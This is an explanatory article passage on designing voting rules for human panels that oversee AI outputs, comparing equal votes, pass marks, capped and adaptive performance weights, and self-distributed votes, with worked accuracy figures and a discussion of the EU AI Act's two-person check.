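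Yet few people would pick reviewers of mathematical proofs by lottery. Ingham and Wiens explain why their objection doesn't rule out choosing experts for such work. Selecting for competence does harm only if competence is linked to other traits that make decisions worse. Engineers who compare two bridge designs may differ from the public in class or gender, but this probably doesn't affect which design they think will stand up. A financial interest in one of the designs could affect it, but organisers can ask about that and exclude anyone who has one. Reviewing proofs and code is similar. Deciding what an AI system should be allowed to do is closer to politics, because people's backgrounds and values affect their answers.

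Someone who accepts that an organiser may choose reviewers by competence can't object to weights merely because they rank people, but other objections apply more strongly to weights. Brennan's argument supports a minimum standard, not a ranking of the people who meet it. Finer rankings also need more evidence. The gap between the specialist at 0.75 and someone who guesses at random equals two standard errors after about 28 test questions, while the gap between the specialist and a generalist takes 76. An organiser who has asked only 30 questions can therefore justify leaving out the guesser much more easily than giving the specialist more votes than the generalist.

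Weights can also concentrate power in a way that selection alone doesn't. On a panel of five with equal votes, no member can prevail without the agreement of at least two others. But if one member holds more than half the total weight, that person's undetected bias, or a bribe to them, could decide every verdict.

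## What arrangements lie between equal votes and full performance weighting?

An organiser can keep most of the accuracy of performance weighting while keeping overseers' votes closer to equal. One way is to set a pass mark and give everyone who passes an equal vote. The organiser can also limit how far weights differ, start with equal weights and adjust them as answers arrive, or let overseers choose which questions to use their votes on.

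### A pass mark followed by equal votes

A pass mark gives one vote to each overseer who scores high enough on a test and none to the rest. The organiser can also fix the size of the group and take the top scorers.

Shapley and Grofman's panel has two members who are each right 90% of the time and three who are each right 60% of the time. The panel is right 87.7% of the time with equal votes and 92.7% with the best weights. If the organiser keeps only the two strong members and one weak one, equal votes give 91.8% accuracy, over four fifths of the possible improvement. Dropping the last weak member lowers accuracy to 90.0%, because the remaining two have to break ties at random.

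Small groups of good judges also do well with real data. In *The wisdom of select crowds*, Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014) used simulations and 90 existing datasets to study averages of people's estimates. They found that groups of five knowledgeable judges were very accurate in a wide range of settings. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that small, elite groups of forecasters beat larger, less select ones in both prediction markets and polls.

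*A (mainly epistemic) case for multiple-vote majority rule* (Bradley and Thompson, 2011) compares a pass mark with full weighting in simulated groups. Under the pass mark, only the most competent members vote, and their votes count equally. Each group was divided into fifths, whose members had a 14%, 30%, 51%, 72% or 88% chance of being right. In groups of 15, equal votes for everyone were right 54% of the time, equal votes for only the best fifth 96%, and log-odds weights 99%. The pass mark did nearly as well as the weights, but two fifths of these voters were usually wrong, so both methods would help less with overseers already screened for competence.

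Setting a pass mark takes less data than setting weights, but a short test is still unreliable for people near the mark. Suppose the organiser asks 20 test questions and requires 14 correct answers. Someone who guesses passes 6% of the time, an overseer with a competence of 0.60 passes 25% of the time, one with 0.75 passes 79% of the time, and one with 0.90 almost always passes.

Overseers are treated most unequally at that cutoff. An overseer with 13 correct answers has no vote, while one with 14 has the same vote as someone with 20.

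### Two competent people under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a version of this arrangement for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by their faces. Under Article 14(5), as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an organisation that uses such a system may not act on an identification until two or more people have each checked it separately and agreed that it is right. These people must be competent, trained and authorised to do the job, but the article sets no test or pass mark for competence.

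The two people have equal power, and either can block an identification. Suppose each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, the pair confirms only 1% of false matches but rejects 19% of true ones. If their errors on false matches have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both see the same blurred image, the pair confirms 5.5% of them. Checking separately stops one person from copying the other, but it doesn't make their errors independent.

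The requirement does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delays the rules for these systems until 2 December 2027, according to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Even then, the two-person rule will not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, all areas where a false match can do serious harm, if EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

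### Partial weights and caps

Instead of excluding anyone, an organiser can calculate performance weights and pull them part of the way towards equality. If $a_i$ is overseer $i$'s share of the total performance weight on a panel of $n$, the partial weight is

$$w_i = (1-\lambda)\,a_i + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives full performance weighting, and setting it to 1 gives equal weighting. The table starts from log-odds weights and applies the formula to four overseers with accuracy 0.60 and one with accuracy 0.90.

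| $\lambda$ | Strongest overseer's share of the weight | The strongest overseer prevails with | Panel's accuracy | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.5% | nobody | 90.0% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 53.8% | nobody | 90.0% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 48.1% | one other | 89.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 38.8% | one other | 89.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 29.4% | two others | 78.6% | 11.4 |
| 1 | 20.0% | two others | 78.6% | 11.4 |

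Accuracy falls in steps because a change in the weights matters only when it changes who can outvote whom. Moving the weights halfway to equality lowers accuracy by one point, while moving them three quarters of the way lowers it as much as equal votes do. An organiser should therefore check which coalitions can win under the partial weights rather than assume that half the adjustment has half the effect.

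A cap is more direct. The organiser calculates the weights as usual but keeps each overseer's share below half the total. On this panel, any cap between a third and a half of the total gives the same result as the middle rows of the table. A cap below a third loses the full 11.4 points.

The one-point loss comes from the about 36 items in 1,000 on which the four weaker overseers all vote against the strongest. They are right on 13 of these and wrong on 23, so the cap adds about ten errors per 1,000 items. The broken proof that four generalists accept and a specialist rejects is one of the 23 they get wrong.

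In return, the cap limits the damage if the organiser has overrated someone. If the overseer rated at 0.90 is really at 0.75, the capped panel is right 76.3% of the time, compared with 75.0% without the cap. If the overseer is really at 0.60, the figures are 63.6% and 60.0%. Partial weights protect against estimation error in the same way.

A cap protects less well against bribery than equal votes do. If someone bribes the strongest overseer to vote the wrong way on an item, the capped panel gets it right only when all four others vote correctly, which happens 13% of the time. With equal votes, three of the four are enough, and the panel is right 48% of the time.

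Capping each member's weight also doesn't stop a small group from dominating. On Shapley and Grofman's panel, each of the two strong members has about 39% of the total log-odds weight, so a cap of just under half doesn't affect either of them. They still decide every item on which they agree, which Mill's condition would forbid.

Partial weights and caps need the same kind of test data as full performance weighting, but a cap can work with less of it. On this panel, the organiser only has to know who the strongest overseer is and roughly how far ahead they are to set a cap.

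### Weights that move as answers arrive

An organiser with no test data can start with equal weights and change them as the correct answers become known. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) developed the standard method in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a computer science paper on combining prediction programs. Every overseer starts with a weight of 1, and the side with more weight wins. When the panel turns out to be wrong, the organiser multiplies the weight of each overseer who voted for the wrong answer by a fixed number $\beta$, such as 0.5.

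The method comes with a guarantee that holds even if the overseers share errors or their competence changes. The argument is short:

1. When the panel errs, the overseers who were wrong hold at least half the total weight. Multiplying their weights by $\beta$ leaves at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of the total.
2. With $N$ overseers, the total weight after $M$ panel errors is at most $N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M$.
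3. An overseer who has made $m$ errors still has a weight of at least $\beta^m$, and the total can't be smaller than that.
4. Solving for $M$ gives

$$M \le \frac{\ln N + m\ln(1/\beta)}{\ln\frac{2}{1+\beta}}$$

With five overseers, $\beta$ set to 0.5 and a best member who errs 20 times, the panel makes at most 53 errors. This guarantee is weak because a nearly even split can result in a whole error.

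It helps if the organiser picks one overseer at random for each decision, with probability equal to that overseer's share of the weight, and follows their vote. When the weighted vote is nearly evenly split, this rule makes about half an error on average. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) proves that the best random rule has half the error bound of the best non-random one, apart from negligible terms.

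In the random version, the organiser updates the weights after every decision:

$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{i,t}}$$

Here $\ell_{i,t}$ is 1 if overseer $i$ was wrong on decision $t$ and 0 if they were right, and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights move. The panel's regret is the number of errors it makes beyond those of the overseer who turns out to have been best. A theorem by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, restated in *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025), says that over $n$ decisions the expected regret is at most

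$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8}, \quad\text{which is}\quad \sqrt{\frac{n}{2}\ln N} \quad\text{when}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{n}}$$

For five overseers and 200 decisions, the best $\eta$ is about 0.25, so each error multiplies an overseer's weight by about 0.78. The expected regret is at most $\sqrt{100 \times 1.609}$, or about 12.7 errors. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) shows that no method can improve on this formula by a constant factor when there are many overseers and decisions.

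The guarantee limits the panel's errors relative to those of its best member, not relative to equal votes. If the best overseer has a competence of 0.90 and the other four have 0.60, the best one makes about 20 errors in 200 decisions. The panel should then make fewer than 33, compared with about 43 under equal votes. If the best overseer's competence is only 0.75, the limit rises to about 63 errors, while equal votes would produce about 53. Moving weights might still do better than equal votes in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

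Overseers have equal weight only at the start. If everyone on the panel with the 0.90 member errs at their usual rate, that member's share of the weight grows from 20% to 35% after ten decisions, 53% after 20 and 92% after 50. Littlestone and Warmuth also describe a version that sets a minimum weight. They designed it for cases where the best member changes over time, since a member whose weight has almost vanished would take too long to recover. This makes it useful for panels of AI models that companies keep updating, and it also gives every member's vote some weight.

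The method needs no test, but the correct answers must become known soon enough to be useful. The votes stay equal until they do, even if that takes ten years.

### How moving weights can tempt overseers to misreport

Overseers who care about their influence may gain more of it by misreporting their beliefs than by being honest. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, give the example of FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website that publicly scored pollsters and gave more influence to those with better scores. They show that the usual rules for updating weights can reward misreporting even when the score itself is strictly proper, as the Brier score is.

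In their example, all overseers start with equal weights and state the probability of an event. One overseer believes it is 50%, and all the others say 0%. With five overseers, suppose that the organiser multiplies each weight by 1 minus a quarter of the overseer's Brier score. The lone overseer then maximises their expected share of the total weight by saying about 54%. If the event happens, the other four lose a lot of weight, so each unit of weight the lone overseer keeps is a larger share of the total. Saying more than 50% improves their score in that case, at the expense of a worse score if the event doesn't happen. The gain in expected share is tiny here, at less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

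The remedy is to update the shares directly. If $\pi_{i,t}$ is overseer $i$'s share of the weight and $\ell_{i,t}$ is now their Brier score, the new share is

$$\pi_{i,t+1} = \pi_{i,t}\left(1 - \eta\left(\ell_{i,t} - \sum_j \pi_{j,t}\,\ell_{j,t}\right)\right)$$

The sum is the panel's weighted average score, so overseers gain influence by beating the average and lose it by falling short. The shares always add up to 1, so the organiser never has to rescale them, which is what created the temptation to misreport. An overseer's new share falls linearly as their score gets worse, so the report that gives the best expected score also gives the most expected influence. In the example, the lone overseer expects a share of 21.0% by honestly saying 50%, and slightly less by saying 54%.

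This rule has a weaker guarantee. Its regret is at most $2\sqrt{T\ln K}$ for $K$ overseers and $T$ decisions, or about 36 for five overseers and 200 decisions, measured in Brier score instead of whole errors. In practice the difference may be small. Freeman and colleagues tested the rule on forecasts of American football games, 267 per season. It did almost exactly as well as the closest ordinary rule, though a third method, which doesn't guarantee honest reporting, beat both. All the methods received the same forecasts, so the test didn't measure any harm from misreporting.

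The remedy works for overseers who think only about their influence on the next decision. Those who plan further ahead can still gain by misreporting, but Freeman and colleagues found only negligible gains in their examples. They proposed another method for such overseers, based on lotteries, but could not prove that its average regret per decision shrinks to zero. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) proves that it does for a related method. That method's regret grows with the number of overseers roughly as $\sqrt{K}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, a modest increase on a panel of five. The guarantee that overseers will report honestly assumes that they treat the questions as unrelated.

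Most organisers probably don't need the more elaborate method. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) reports an earlier result that, under a standard updating rule, even overseers who plan ahead have no reason to move their reports by more than an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. All these results assume that overseers want influence for its own sake. An overseer who wants a particular output approved may be willing to give up some later influence for it.

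### Votes that overseers distribute themselves

Bradley and Thompson propose a rule that gives everyone the same total number of votes. If a group has ten yes-or-no questions to settle, each member gets ten votes and can spread them evenly or put several on one question. Members who want the group to be right will put more votes on the questions they know most about.

A panel of five overseers might judge five outputs, each in a different overseer's field. Each overseer is right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time in the others. If they each cast one vote on every output, the panel is right 78.6% of the time. If they each put all five votes on the output in their own field, it is right 90.0% of the time, the same as with log-odds weights. Each overseer still has five votes in total, but only one overseer decides each output.

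The rule needs no test scores, but it relies on people knowing their own strengths. Suppose one of the five misjudges theirs and puts all their votes on a colleague's output. Nobody votes on the output in that person's own field, so the organiser has to toss a coin. If the two disagree about the colleague's output, each is equally likely to prevail. Average accuracy falls to 79.0%, which removes nearly all of the gain. Spreading the votes more evenly would reduce this risk.

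In Bradley and Thompson's simulations, members had the same mix of competence as before, but each was strong on some questions and weak on others. Letting members cast two or three votes on their best questions and none on their worst worked about as well as a pass mark. Groups of 15 that voted this way were right 97% of the time. Screened overseers would again gain less.

Bradley and Thompson argue that overseers only need to rank their own abilities, which is easier than saying how much better they are than someone else. They cite a study by Kruger and Dunning in which weak performers overrated themselves and strong ones underrated themselves. People's self-ratings still tracked their actual ability at logic and humour, but not at grammar. The study compared different people rather than each person's own abilities, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

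They also consider the objection that members who want the truth and know their own strengths should tell each other and agree on performance weights. They reply that members' rankings of their own strengths don't contain enough information to set the weights, because knowing that two colleagues are each better at algebra than at statistics doesn't show which of them is better at algebra.

Letting overseers distribute their own votes is risky when they have something to gain. An overseer who wants one output approved can put every vote on it, which looks the same as concentrating votes because of expertise. This arrangement is safer for a batch of routine reviews than for a batch with one decision far more important than the rest.

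### Publishing both results

An organiser can also publish the equal-weight and weighted verdicts side by side for every item. This needs the same data as performance weighting and almost no extra work. It lets everyone see when the weights changed the outcome, although the votes remain unequal.

The organiser could compute both a weighted verdict and an equal vote, then send the items on which they disagree to a second reviewer. If four overseers are each right 60% of the time and a fifth is right 90% of the time, the two verdicts agree on 791 items in 1,000, and the shared verdict is right 93% of the time. On the other 209, the weighted verdict is right 161 times and the equal vote 48 times. Checking those 209 items is a better use of the second reviewer's time than checking items at random.

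The organiser can also use the disagreements to test the weights, if the correct answers arrive later, by counting how often each verdict was right on the items where the two differed. On this panel, about ten disagreements, from roughly 50 decisions in all, would usually be enough to show that the weighted verdict is better. It would take much longer on a panel whose members differ less in competence.

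The organiser has to say in advance which verdict is binding. Otherwise it could look at both and pick the one it likes, and a company reviewing its own AI system would often have a reason to pick "accept".
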